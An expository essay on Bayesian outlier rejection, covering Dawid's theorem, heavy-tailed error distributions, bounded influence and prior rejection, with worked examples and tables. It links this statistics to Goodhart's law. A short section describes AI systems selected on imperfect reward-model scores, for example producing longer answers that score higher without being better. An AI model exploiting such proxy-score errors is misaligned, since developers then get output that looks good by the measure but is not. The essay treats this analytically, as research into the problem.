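# Bayesian outlier rejection and heavy-tailed errors: what statisticians proved before the Goodhart tail theorems

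## True value, error and heavy tails

A statistical model has the property of Bayesian outlier rejection if its conclusions stop depending on an observation that lies far enough from all the other evidence. Whether a model has this property depends on the tails of its probability distributions, meaning how quickly the chance of an extreme value shrinks as the value grows. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave a simple example in 1961, and A. P. Dawid proved a general theorem in 1973. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews some fifty years of work on the subject.

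Closely related mathematics has since appeared in research on artificial intelligence. Developers often train or select AI systems by a score that only approximates what they want. Starting in 2023, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied how very strong selection on such a score affects what the developers want, and found that the effect depends on the tail of the score's error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sets out the resulting theorems, which start from the same equation that the statisticians had used for decades.

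### One score, two parts

Let V be the true value, a quantity that somebody cares about and cannot see directly. They see a score U instead, and the difference between the two is the error X:

U = V + X

*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of a company that shows two versions of a web page to different users and measures the change in sales. V is the real effect of the new version and U is the measured effect. A measured gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but a gain of 50% with the same margin probably means that somebody set up the experiment wrongly. The error X therefore has to include both chance differences in which users turned up and mistakes in running the test, which are rare but can be enormous.

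In the basic model, the true value V and the error X are independent, so knowing V gives no information about X. Each has a density, a curve where the area under it over any interval is the probability that the variable falls in that interval. The density of V is g, and the density of X is f. Bayesians call g the prior, which describes what one believes about V before seeing the score.

Now a score u arrives. For any candidate true value v to be the right one, two things must have happened together. The true value was v, which has density g(v), and the error was exactly the gap between score and value, which has density f(u − v). Independence allows one to multiply the two. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the density of V once the score is known:

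p(v | u) = g(v) f(u − v) / ∫ g(w) f(u − w) dw

The integral in the denominator is the same for every v and only makes the total probability equal 1, so the posterior is proportional to the numerator, g(v) f(u − v).

The product is symmetric in the true value and the error. The posterior density of the error X at x is proportional to f(x) g(u − x), the same expression with the roles exchanged. The valuable part of the score and the nuisance part enter the algebra in the same way, so any difference in how they behave must come from the shapes of g and f.

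Suppose the prior and the errors are both centred on 0, and the score u is 10. The factor g(v) is largest near v = 0, while f(u − v) is largest near v = 10, and no value of v makes both large. O'Hagan and Pericchi call this a conflict, meaning that different sources of information suggest quite different plausible regions for the same quantity. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) explains that statisticians in this tradition also think of an outlier this way, as one source of information in conflict with the rest. Which values of v remain plausible depends on how small g and f become far from their centres.

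### Light and heavy tails

Four distributions are enough to show the range. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a density proportional to e^(−y²/2). The double exponential, also called the Laplace distribution, has density ½e^(−|y|), two exponential curves back to back. The Student t distribution has a parameter d, its degrees of freedom, and a density proportional to (1 + y²/d)^(−(d+1)/2); far out, the chance of exceeding y falls like y to the power −d. The Cauchy distribution is the Student t with d = 1. Their formulas give these chances of a value above 3, 6 and 10:

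| Distribution | Above 3 | Above 6 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 741 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Double exponential | 1 in 40 | 1 in 807 | 1 in 44,000 |
| Student t, d = 3 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 216 | 1 in 940 |
| Cauchy | 1 in 10 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 32 |

Between 3 and 10, the chance of a larger error falls by a factor of about three for the Cauchy and more than 10²⁰ for the normal. Some of the gap at any one point arises because the Cauchy is also wider in the middle, with half its values within 1 of the centre, against 0.67 for the normal. But shrinking the Cauchy until the middle halves match still leaves a 1 in 47 chance of exceeding 10. An error that large is practically impossible under the normal model but only uncommon under the Cauchy.

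Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, point out that "heavy" is a relative word and needs a point of comparison. The usual choice is the exponential distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding y falls more slowly than any exponential, however slow. Kwa and colleagues write the condition as a limit: for every t > 0,

e^(ty) · Pr(X > y) → ∞ as y → ∞

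Every other distribution is light-tailed. The normal is light-tailed by a wide margin, while the double exponential is on the boundary. Every Student t is heavy-tailed because its density falls as a power of y, which is eventually slower than any exponential. This is true even with d = 30, when the middle of the curve is hard to tell from a normal. The Cauchy's tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the average of a thousand draws has the same distribution as a single draw. The definition covers only large positive values, but the same test can be applied to −X for large negative ones.

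Nair and colleagues concede that the exponential distribution may look like an arbitrary boundary between light and heavy tails. They also warn that five people from different fields may give five definitions of "heavy-tailed", some reserving the term for distributions with infinite variance or for one particular distribution. They defend the boundary by arguing that distributions on either side behave in qualitatively different ways and need different mathematics. The difference is clearest in sums of random variables.

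### One large cause or several moderate ones

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines polling 50 students in a lecture and finding that their heights add up to about 300 feet and their Instagram followers to 1,025,000. Both totals are high. The heights probably add up to so much because many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The follower count is probably high because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers, while the rest have ordinary numbers. Wierman calls the first pattern, in which many parts are each somewhat raised, the conspiracy principle, and the second, in which a single part accounts for nearly all of the total, the catastrophe principle.

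The contrast comes from the densities. Suppose two independent parts have the same distribution, centred on 0, and add up to 10. We can compare an even split, 5 and 5, with a lopsided one, 0 and 10, by multiplying the densities of the parts.

If both parts are normal, the probability density is proportional to e^(−25) for the even split and e^(−50) for the lopsided one, so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. One very large value is far less likely than two moderate ones because the exponent grows in size with the square of the distance from the mean.

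If both parts are double exponential, the products are identical. Moving both parts from 0 to 5 lowers the joint density by the same factor as moving one part from 0 to 10, and every split between the extremes has the same density.

For two Cauchy parts, the lopsided split is instead 6.7 times as likely as the even one. If the total is 100 instead of 10, a split of 0 and 100 is about 625 times as likely as 50 and 50. Far out in a heavy tail, a further increase reduces the density by only a small proportion, so moving one part the whole distance lowers the product less than moving both parts half way. Wierman makes the same comparison with the Weibull family, whose tails range from light through exponential to heavy as the shape parameter changes. When g and f are equal, the product for a split of v and 10 − v is g(v) f(10 − v), which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to the posterior density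 of v given a score of 10.

The theorems about large sums usually ask for slightly more than a heavy tail. They ask for a subexponential distribution, one in which two independent draws X₁ and X₂ satisfy

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > y) / Pr(X₁ > y) → 2 as y → ∞

The 2 has a simple reading. When exceeding y is rare, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds it is about twice the chance for a single draw. If the sum exceeds y no more often than that, then in the limit a large sum happens because one of the draws was large by itself. At y = 10 the ratio for the Cauchy is already 1.98. For the double exponential it is 6 and keeps growing with y, and for the normal it is about 100 billion, since nearly all sums above 10 come from two moderate draws. The Cauchy and the other Student t distributions are subexponential, as are the heavy-tailed distributions in common use; the exceptions are mostly built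 for the purpose. (Some textbooks use "subexponential" for almost the opposite property, a tail that falls at least as fast as an exponential.)

People disagree about whether extreme events in the real world usually have one large cause or several smaller ones. Scott Sumner argued that they generally have multiple causes, and gave as an example Bob Beamon's record long jump of 8.9 metres at the 1968 Olympics, where critics of the record pointed to the following wind and the thin air of Mexico City. Cunningham replies that the jump was too far outside the normal pattern of records to be the sum of small advantages, so we should expect a single large cause. Beamon's rivals had the same wind and air and did not come close, which is evidence against those two explanations, but one jump is weak evidence about the shape of a tail. Nair and colleagues describe how researchers in one field after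 another have claimed to find heavy tails using intuitive but flawed tools, and how more careful analysis later refuted some of the claims. If the parts are subexponential, we should expect one large cause, but whether they are is an empirical question that is hard to answer because extreme observations are scarce.

In these examples the parts share one distribution, but a score's true value and its error can have different distributions. Dawid's theorem concerns a surprising score when the error has the heavier tail.

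### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Strathern's version is the best known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

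Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. Selection can push a system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds (extremal), an intervention can break the causal link between them (causal), or other agents can exploit the measure for their own goals (adversarial). Regressional Goodhart, the fourth, requires none of these. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, because a high score is partly due to high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.

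Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as the goal plus normal noise. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, writes this sum as U = V + X, where U is the score, V the true value and X the error. If V and X are independent and standard normal, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2, while a score of 8 implies an expected true value of 4. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that this shortfall is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but that selecting for higher scores still raises the expected value of the goal.

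*Embedded Agency* accordingly says this form seems the easiest to beat, and advises "just use Bayes!" The advice is sound but incomplete, because applying Bayes' theorem requires choosing g and f, and the reassuring answer above came from making both normal. Kwa and colleagues show that with a sufficiently heavy error tail, the benefit of selection can vanish.

The scores that concern Kwa and colleagues come from reward models. Developers build a reward model by collecting human judgements of an AI system's answers and training a model to predict them. They then use its predictions to train the system further or to select among its answers. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward model always has some error, with causes that include limited data and human biases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because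 informative answers run long. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and selecting on its score will yield longer answers that are no better.

A statistician who observes an outlier u wants to know how much of it is the true value v and how much is measurement error, given a prior density g for the true value and a density f for the errors. The posterior density of v is proportional to g(v) f(u − v). The same formula applies when a developer keeps the output with the highest reward-model score u, where g describes how quality varies among the candidate outputs and f describes how the reward model's errors vary.

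## When a surprising observation is ignored: Dawid's theorem

Suppose we measure the same quantity six times and get 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. Each measurement is a score U = V + X, where the true value V stays the same and the error X is drawn independently each time. If the errors are normal with variance 1, and the prior on V is so wide that it has almost no effect, a standard Bayesian analysis gives a normal posterior for V centred on the average of the six numbers, 5.5. This is a strange answer because 5.5 is far from every measurement.

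The measurement closest to 5.5 is 2.6. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.41, so it puts 95% of the probability between 4.7 and 6.3, where there are no data. Most people looking at the list would guess that V is about 1.5, the average of the first five measurements, and that something went wrong with the sixth. A few might suspect that the sixth was right and the other five shared a fault, but hardly anyone would settle on 5.5.

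*Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) describes this kind of result as an undesirable compromise, in which the posterior concentrates on values that no source of information supports. The compromise occurs because the distributions are normal. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) explains that with a normal prior and a single normal observation, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation. The weights depend only on the two variances, so they stay the same however far apart the prior mean and the observation are. In our example, each measurement has a weight of one sixth, so raising the sixth measurement by 6 raises the estimate by 1, whether that measurement starts at 2 or at 2 million. The posterior standard deviation stays at 0.41 however far the sixth measurement is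 from the others.

The traditional remedy is to delete the odd measurement before analysing the rest. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) reviewed a hundred years of proposed criteria for doing this. Statisticians had generally treated the criteria as significance tests, and Anscombe suggested thinking of them as insurance policies: one accepts sometimes discarding good data in return for protection against bad data. But a deletion rule needs a cutoff, so a tiny change in a measurement near the cutoff can determine whether it counts in full or not at all.

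Deleting data by a separate rule is also awkward for a Bayesian, since Bayes' theorem is supposed to determine how much each observation counts. Sivia argues in *Dealing with Duff Data* that the classical outlier problem does not really exist in a Bayesian analysis, because detecting an outlier is a sign that the model is inadequate. Here the inadequate part is our assumption that we knew for certain that every error had variance 1.

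### A separate variance for each measurement

De Finetti gave up that certainty in a 1961 paper in the proceedings of the Fourth Berkeley Symposium. He supposed that each measurement has its own unknown error variance. If we knew the variances, the best estimate of V would be an average of the measurements, weighted in inverse proportion to their error variances. Since we don't, we have to infer the variances from the same data.

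The measurements between 0.3 and 2.6 give no sign of an unusually large variance, but the sixth does. If V is about 1.5, its error is 24. An error of that size is ordinary under a normal distribution with variance 576 (standard deviation 24), and its density there is more than 10¹²³ times as high as under a normal distribution with variance 1. Even if we had thought beforehand that only one measurement in a million had such a large variance, we would now be almost certain that this was one of them. A measurement with a variance of several hundred has very little weight in the average.

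So the sixth measurement loses its influence through Bayes' theorem, without anyone having to delete it. This requires a prior for the variances that leaves some probability on large values.

We can see what this does to the error density f by averaging over the unknown variance. It is easier to work with the precision λ, which is 1 divided by the variance. Given λ, the error has a normal density proportional to

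λ^(1/2) e^(−λx²/2)

Now let λ vary from one measurement to the next according to a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with density proportional to

λ^(d/2 − 1) e^(−λd/2)

This has mean 1 for every d, and the precisions vary more when d is small. Multiplying the two expressions gives

λ^((d+1)/2 − 1) e^(−λ(d + x²)/2)

and integrating over all positive λ leaves something proportional to (d + x²)^(−(d+1)/2). Apart from a constant, that is (1 + x²/d)^(−(d+1)/2), which is the Student t density with d degrees of freedom. A Student t error is therefore a normal error whose variance we do not know. Distributions that one can build this way are called scale mixtures of normals, and *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* credits Mike West with using the whole class to model errors in 1984.

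The same calculation gives the weight of each measurement. If a measurement is a distance r from the true value, the expected precision of its error, after seeing it, is

(d + 1) / (d + r²)

With d = 5, a measurement 1 unit from the true value has a weight of 1, as in the normal model, and one 24 units away has a weight of about 0.01. The most probable value of V is the average of the measurements with these weights, but the weights depend on V, so one has to find it by trial and error or by repeated calculation.

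Dennis Lindley followed with an approximate analysis in 1968. According to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, he suggested that replacing normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones would make the posterior less sensitive to anomalies like outliers. It was not yet known exactly which distributions would do this, or whether the outlier's influence would vanish or only become small.

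### Dawid's conditions

Dawid answered both questions in 1973, in a four-page paper in *Biometrika*. He considered a single score u = v + x, where the true value v has prior density g and the error x has density f, both known. He worked directly with the shapes of these densities, so he did not need the errors to be scale mixtures of normals. The theorem describes the posterior for V as u goes to infinity, and a mirror-image version covers scores that go to minus infinity. The theorem has three conditions.

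The error density must be flat far out. For any distance h and any tolerance ε > 0, there has to be a point A such that

|f(y′) − f(y)| < ε f(y) whenever y > A and |y′ − y| < h

"Flat" here is relative to the height of the density. f may keep falling towards 0, but far enough out, a step of fixed length must change it by only a tiny percentage. For the Cauchy distribution, stepping back from 10 to 9 raises the density by 23%, from 100 to 99 by 2%, and from 1,000 to 999 by 0.2%. For the double exponential, stepping back by 1 multiplies the density by 2.72 no matter how far out it starts, so the condition fails. The normal distribution fails by much more, since stepping back from 10 to 9 multiplies the density by about 13,000, and the factor keeps growing further out.

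The error density must also be regular far out. There have to be constants B and M such that

0 < f(y′) < M f(y) whenever y′ > y > B

This condition lets f rise again, but never above M times an earlier value. Any density that decreases beyond some point satisfies it, including all the error distributions discussed so far.

Finally, the prior must give little enough probability to extreme true values. Dawid defined

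k(v) = sup f(u − v) / f(u)

where the supremum, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, is over all scores u. He then required that

∫ k(v) g(v) dv < ∞

The ratio f(u − v)/f(u) is the density of the score u if the true value is v, divided by its density if the true value is 0. So k(v) is the strongest evidence that any single score could give for v over 0. With Cauchy errors and v = 10, the maximum is about 102, at a score of about 10.1, so no score, however high, can favour a true value of 10 over a true value of 0 by more than about 102 to 1. With normal errors the ratio is e^(uv − v²/2), which has no maximum because it grows without limit as u increases.

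For Cauchy errors, k(v) is never more than v² + 2, so any prior with a finite variance meets the requirement. For Student t errors, k(v) grows like |v|^(d+1). The prior density must fall fast enough that its product with k(v) has a finite integral, so the prior must have a lighter tail than the errors, by a margin that later authors reduced. A normal prior meets the requirement for any d.

### The proof

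The argument starts from the posterior density g(v) f(u − v) / ∫ g(w) f(u − w) dw. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by f(u) does not change the value of the fraction, and gives

p(v | u) = g(v) [f(u − v)/f(u)] / ∫ g(w) [f(u − w)/f(u)] dw

For a fixed v, u − v and u both move far into the tail as u grows, but they still differ by v. Since f is flat far out, f(u − v)/f(u) tends to 1, so the numerator tends to g(v).

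We want the denominator to tend to ∫ g(w) dw, which is 1. The integrand tends to g(w) for each fixed w, but this alone does not guarantee that the integral tends to 1. When w is close to u, the ratio is about f(0)/f(u), which is enormous for large u. These values of w are the true values that would explain the score without a large error. As u increases, this region moves past every fixed w, but it could still contribute a substantial area to the integral however large u becomes.

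The condition on k(v) rules this out. By definition, the ratio f(u − w)/f(u) is at most k(w), so the expression inside the integral is at most g(w) k(w) for every u. That bound does not depend on u and has a finite integral. The dominated convergence theorem, a standard result in analysis, applies to exactly this situation. If a family of functions stays below one fixed function of finite area, then the limit of their integrals is the integral of their limit. The denominator therefore tends to 1, and

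p(v | u) → g(v) as u → ∞

The posterior for V returns to the prior, as if nobody had observed the score, so the error must account for almost all of u.

When v is negative, u − v is greater than u, so regularity keeps the ratio f(u − v)/f(u) below M for all scores u above B. Very negative true values therefore cannot stop a large positive score from being ignored, and only the prior's upper tail needs checking.

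Double exponential errors, by contrast, narrowly fail the flatness condition. For u > v, their ratio is e^v instead of 1. The posterior stops changing once u is large, but it settles at a distribution other than the prior, so the score keeps a limited influence.

The theorem does not show whether a particular extreme score is an error. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* attributes the result to our believing the prior information more than the observation. We express that belief when we give f the heavier tail, before any conflict occurs. If the sixth measurement came from a much better instrument than the other five, a model that gave its error the same heavy-tailed distribution would reject the best measurement in the set.

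### Averages need a further condition

When the posterior density converges to the prior density, so does the probability of any range of true values. The posterior mean and variance need not converge, because an average can depend heavily on an unlikely but very large value. Dawid's paper has the title "Posterior Expectations for Large Observations", and he gave an additional condition to cover them. For the posterior expectation of some function m(V) to return to its prior expectation, it is enough that

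∫ |m(v)| k(v) g(v) dv < ∞

The proof is the same as before, with m(v) inside the integral. For the posterior mean, m(v) = v. With Cauchy errors, k(v) grows like v², so the proof requires |V|³ to have a finite average under the prior.

A standard normal prior satisfies this. With standard normal errors, the expected true value is 5 for a score of 10 and 50 for a score of 100. With Cauchy errors, the expected true value for a large score u is approximately 2/u, so it falls from about 0.2 for a score of 10 to about 0.02 for a score of 100.

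A posterior average can fail to tend to its prior value if the errors are still Cauchy but the prior is a Student t with d = 2.5 instead of a normal. This prior has a variance of 5, so it meets Dawid's main condition and the posterior density tends to the prior. But a small chance always remains that the score is genuine and V is close to u. For large u, this chance is roughly g(u)/f(u), which falls like u^(−1.5). It is about 0.6% at a score of 100 and about 0.0006% at 10,000. Since V² is then close to u², this possibility adds a term to the posterior average of V² that grows like u² × u^(−1.5) = u^(0.5). The term is about 56 at a score of 100 and about 565 at 10,000. The posterior variance therefore grows without limit even though the probability that the score is genuine goes to 0.

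### The sixth measurement again

Dawid's theorem concerns a single score and the example has six, but we can apply Bayes' theorem in stages, using the posterior from the first five measurements as the prior for the sixth. Suppose all the errors are Student t with d = 5 and scale 1, and that the original prior is again too wide to matter. Each of the first five measurements contributes a factor that falls like |v|^(−6), so after all five the density of V falls like |v|^(−30). For these errors k(v) grows like |v|⁶. The product of the density and k(v) therefore falls like |v|^(−24), which has a finite integral even after multiplying by |v|, so both of Dawid's integral conditions hold easily.

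So if we replace the sixth measurement with a variable z and increase it, the posterior mean should eventually return to what the first five measurements gave. That is 1.51, slightly different from their plain average because the Student t model does not weight them equally. The means for several values of z, with those of the normal model for comparison, are:

| Sixth measurement z | Posterior mean, normal errors | Posterior mean, Student t errors (d = 5) |
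|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.68 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.57 |
| z → ∞ | grows without limit | 1.51 |

With Student t errors, the estimate rises at first and then falls back as the sixth measurement grows. A sixth measurement of 5 puts the estimate 0.32 above the limit, while the actual value of 25.5 puts it only 0.06 above. The two models nearly agree in the first few rows, so using Student t errors changes the estimate little when the data are unremarkable.

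The weights explain the turning point. A measurement affects the estimate by its weight times its distance from the true value, which for Student t errors is

(d + 1) r / (d + r²)

In the normal model the weight is constant, so the effect grows in proportion to r. Here it grows only until r = √d, which is about 2.2 when d = 5. Beyond that point the weight falls faster than the distance grows, and for very large r the effect is about (d + 1)/r. So the estimate should peak when the sixth measurement is around 4 or 5, as it does in the table.

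This handles borderline cases better than a deletion rule can. A sixth measurement of 5 might be a faulty reading or an ordinary one with a fairly large error, and the estimate of 1.83 lies between the 1.51 we would get by discarding it and the 2.08 from the normal model. As z increases, it becomes steadily more probable that the reading is faulty, and the estimate moves smoothly towards 1.51, with no cutoff at which the measurement is dropped.

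*On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (2026) recounts that O'Hagan formally defined this behaviour in 1979. He called a model "outlier prone" if the posterior from n + 1 measurements tends to the posterior from n as the extra measurement goes to infinity. The term describes a model that allows for outliers and can therefore disregard them. Normal models are not outlier prone, but Student t models are, at least for a location parameter, which is a quantity like V that shifts the whole distribution of the scores without changing its shape.

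### When the size of the errors is unknown

So far we have assumed that the errors have a known scale, which we set to 1. In practice one often has to estimate how large the errors typically are from the same data, and an outlier is then harder to get rid of. Andrade and O'Hagan analysed a model in which the scale is the only unknown, using the same steps as in the proof above. If the scale is s, the error density is h(x/s)/s, where h is the density at scale 1. Suppose that h falls like a power of x with exponent d + 1, as the Student t does. Dividing by h(u) and letting u grow, we get

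[h(u/s)/s] / h(u) → s^d

In Dawid's problem the corresponding ratio tended to 1. The results differ because changing V shifts the error by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when the error is large, while changing s divides the error by a fixed factor, which matters as much for an error of a million as for an error of 10.

If p(s) is the prior density for the scale, then under suitable conditions the posterior tends to a density proportional to s^d p(s). The exact size of the outlier no longer matters, but the factor s^d still makes larger scales more probable. Andrade and O'Hagan call this partial rejection. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) shows something similar for fitting a line with unknown slope and scale, where Student t errors reject the conflicting information only partially.

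The trace can be large in a small dataset. In the example of six measurements with d = 5, suppose that we know neither V nor the scale and use the conventional vague prior for the scale, a density proportional to 1/s. After the first five measurements, the posterior density for s falls like s^(−5) when s is large. An extreme sixth measurement multiplies this by s⁵. The two powers cancel, so the product has infinite area and there is no limiting posterior of the kind Andrade and O'Hagan found. The inferred scale grows in proportion to the sixth measurement. The posterior then implies that all six measurements are extremely imprecise, including the five that agree.

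With d = 3, the factor would be s³, the product would fall like s^(−2), and a limit would exist. A limit would also exist with d = 5 if there were seven good measurements instead of five, or if the prior for the scale made enormous values very unlikely.

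## Compromise, bounded influence and rejection of the prior

Dawid's theorem gives conditions under which a surprising score loses all its influence. It doesn't cover errors that fail those conditions, or cases where the prior has the heavier tail. To see what can happen, suppose the true value V has a standard normal prior and the score is u = 6. The prior puts 95% probability on V being between about −2 and 2, so the score is surprising whatever the error density f.

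If the error is also standard normal, the posterior is normal with mean 3 and variance ½. V then has an 84% posterior probability of being between 2 and 4, up from about 2% under the prior. If V is in that range, the error must be too, and that also had a prior probability of about 2%. The estimate of 5.5 from the six measurements is the same kind of compromise.

Other error distributions give very different answers. The table shows the posterior mean of V for several scores, with the same standard normal prior. The double exponential and Cauchy errors both have scale 1.

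| Score u | Normal error | Double exponential error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

We can explain all three columns by how steeply the logarithm of each density falls with distance from its centre. For the standard normal, the slope at distance r is r, so it grows without limit. For the double exponential, the slope is 1 everywhere. For the Cauchy, it is 2r/(1 + r²), which declines towards 0 at large distances.

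Suppose the true value v has a standard normal prior and the observation is 6. As v increases from 0 towards 6, the log prior density falls at rate v, while the log error density rises at a rate that depends on the distance 6 − v. The most probable v is where these rates are equal. With normal errors, the log error density rises at rate 6 − v, so v = 3. With double exponential errors, it always rises at rate 1, so v = 1. With Cauchy errors, it rises at a rate of only about a third when the distance is nearly 6, and the rates are equal at v = 0.34.

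### Bounded influence

The double exponential column stops at 1 instead of returning to 0. For these errors, the ratio f(u − v)/f(u) from Dawid's proof tends to e^v instead of 1, so the posterior tends to something proportional to

g(v) e^v ∝ e^(−v²/2 + v) ∝ e^(−(v − 1)²/2)

which is a normal density with mean 1 and variance 1. (The ratio is never more than e^|v|, and the normal prior gives e^|V| a finite average, so the dominated convergence argument applies again.) The score has moved the prior up by 1 and left its width alone. A score of 6 already has almost the whole of this effect, and a score of 6 million would add practically nothing.

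Statisticians call this bounded influence. The size of the bound depends on both the prior and error densities. If the prior variance is 1 and the error density falls like e^(−b|x|), the limiting mean is b, so a more precise instrument can move the estimate further. With b = 1, increasing the prior variance to 4 raises the limiting mean to 4. The bound can therefore be large, and someone with a vague prior may still change their estimate a lot in response to an absurd score.

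With normal errors, the corresponding ratio is e^(uv − v²/2). Each extra unit of score multiplies this ratio by e^v, whereas with double exponential errors the ratio never exceeds e^v, however large the score. Each increase in u therefore shifts probability towards higher true values, however large u already is. This argument doesn't use the shape of the prior. O'Hagan proved in 1979 that a model with normal errors never rejects an outlier, whatever the prior.

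An extreme prior shows how strong that result is. Suppose V is certain to lie between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and we observe a score of 6 with standard normal error. The error must be at least 5, which has a chance of less than one in a million. The score still moves the posterior mean from 0 to 0.81, and the mean approaches 1 as the score increases. This happens because we assumed normal errors with a known variance, which leaves the possibility of a broken instrument out of the model.

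### Exchanging the tails

So far the prior has stayed normal while the error changed. But V and X have symmetric roles in U = V + X, so every result of this kind has a dual, as Dawid pointed out. To get it, we exchange the two densities and read the conclusion about V as a conclusion about X.

If V has a Cauchy prior and the error X is standard normal, a score of 6 gives an expected error of 0.35 and an expected true value of 5.65. For a score of 20, the expected true value is 19.90. As the score u increases, the posterior for the error tends to its standard normal prior. The posterior for V therefore approaches a normal distribution centred on u with variance 1, as it would under a flat prior, so the prior is rejected and the observation accepted.

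O'Hagan and Pericchi treat prior information, like each observation, as a source that can conflict with the others, so the same theory covers rejecting observations and rejecting the prior. *Bayesian surprise* (2017) describes the two models informally. With a normal prior and Cauchy error, the data can sometimes be far from the true value, but the true value can't be far from 0. With a Cauchy prior and normal error, the true value can be far from 0, but the data can't be far from the true value.

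In the dual case, the prior's influence is bounded. With a double exponential prior and normal error, the prior subtracts about 1 from every large score, so a score of 6 gives an expected true value of 5, and a score of 20 gives 19. *Exact and Approximate Posterior Moments for a Normal Location Parameter* (Pericchi and Smith, 1992) derives the posterior mean for this kind of model. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris had reached nearly the same estimator twenty years earlier by a deliberately ad hoc method, limiting how far a statistical procedure could move any one estimate from its data.

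Efron and Morris also gave the standard example of why someone would want a heavy-tailed prior. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had the best start, at 0.400, against a group mean of 0.265. A normal model moves every player the same fraction of the way towards the group mean, which puts Clemente at 0.290, but he averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season.

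*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reanalysed the data with priors of different tail thickness, matched so that the middle half of each prior covered the same range. The double exponential prior predicted 0.304 for Clemente and the Cauchy prior 0.314. Pericchi and Perez point out that widening the normal prior would not have the same effect, because it would reduce the adjustment for ordinary players as much as for exceptional ones.

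Over all 18 players, the Cauchy prior reduced the mean squared error by 5% compared with the normal. That is a small gain in a small dataset, and it was not uniform across players. A heavy-tailed prior helps when an exceptional record reflects exceptional ability, but it hurts when the record is mostly luck, as it was for Thurman Munson. He started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316. The Cauchy model predicted 0.238 for him, slightly worse than the normal model's 0.245.

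The error in the baseball example is also better understood than the error in most scores. If a batter has the same chance of a hit in every at-bat, the number of hits in 45 at-bats follows a binomial distribution, which has no heavy tail, so it is reasonable in this example to give ability the heavier tail.

### Two heavy tails

Suppose the observation is far from the center of the prior. If the prior and the error distribution are both normal, the posterior is concentrated around a compromise between the two values. If both are Cauchy, their tails are equally heavy and neither the prior nor the observation is rejected, but the posterior has two separate peaks, one near each value.

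We can find the most probable values as before, by setting the two slopes equal:

2v/(1 + v²) = 2(6 − v)/(1 + (6 − v)²)

One solution is v = 3, by symmetry. The others satisfy v(6 − v) = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.17 and v ≈ 5.83. These two are peaks of the posterior density, and v = 3 is the minimum between them. The posterior has two peaks whenever the score u exceeds 2, and as u increases the peaks move closer to 0 and to u. The peak near 0 corresponds to an ordinary true value with a huge error, and the peak near u corresponds to a huge true value with an ordinary error.

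For a score of 6, the posterior mean is 3 in both models, so the mean alone doesn't show how they differ. The normal model puts 84% of the probability between 2 and 4, while the Cauchy model puts only 13% there. The posterior variance is ½ for every score in the normal model, but in the Cauchy model it is 1 + u²/4, which is 10 for a score of 6. It grows with the score because the prior and the score move further apart and the model still favors neither.

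When one tail is heavier, the conflict is eventually resolved, but the posterior can become more uncertain first. O'Hagan described this in a two-page 1981 paper, "A Moment of Indecision". As an observation moves away from the rest of the evidence, the posterior variance rises to a peak and falls only once the observation is far enough away for the model to reject it.

A precise but unreliable instrument shows the effect. Suppose the prior is still standard normal and the error is Cauchy with a scale of 0.1. For a score of 0, the posterior variance is about 0.08, because the score equals the prior mean. For a score of 3.5, it is about 2.1, about twice the prior variance, so we are less certain about V after the measurement than before it. At that score, the posterior has one peak near 0.7 and another very near 3.5. As the score rises further, the upper peak shrinks and the variance returns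 to 1.

A single best estimate is a poor summary in this region. For a score of 3.5, the posterior mean is 1.3, which falls between the two peaks, where the posterior density is low. Someone choosing what to do next would learn more from seeing both explanations, one for each peak, since a second measurement could usually tell them apart.

### Which tail is heavier?

The symmetry makes it hard to know whether to believe an extremely high score. The score is credible if true values have a heavier tail than errors and not credible if errors have the heavier tail, but the formula for the posterior doesn't show which tail is heavier. People who evaluate charities and health programmes have argued about this for years.

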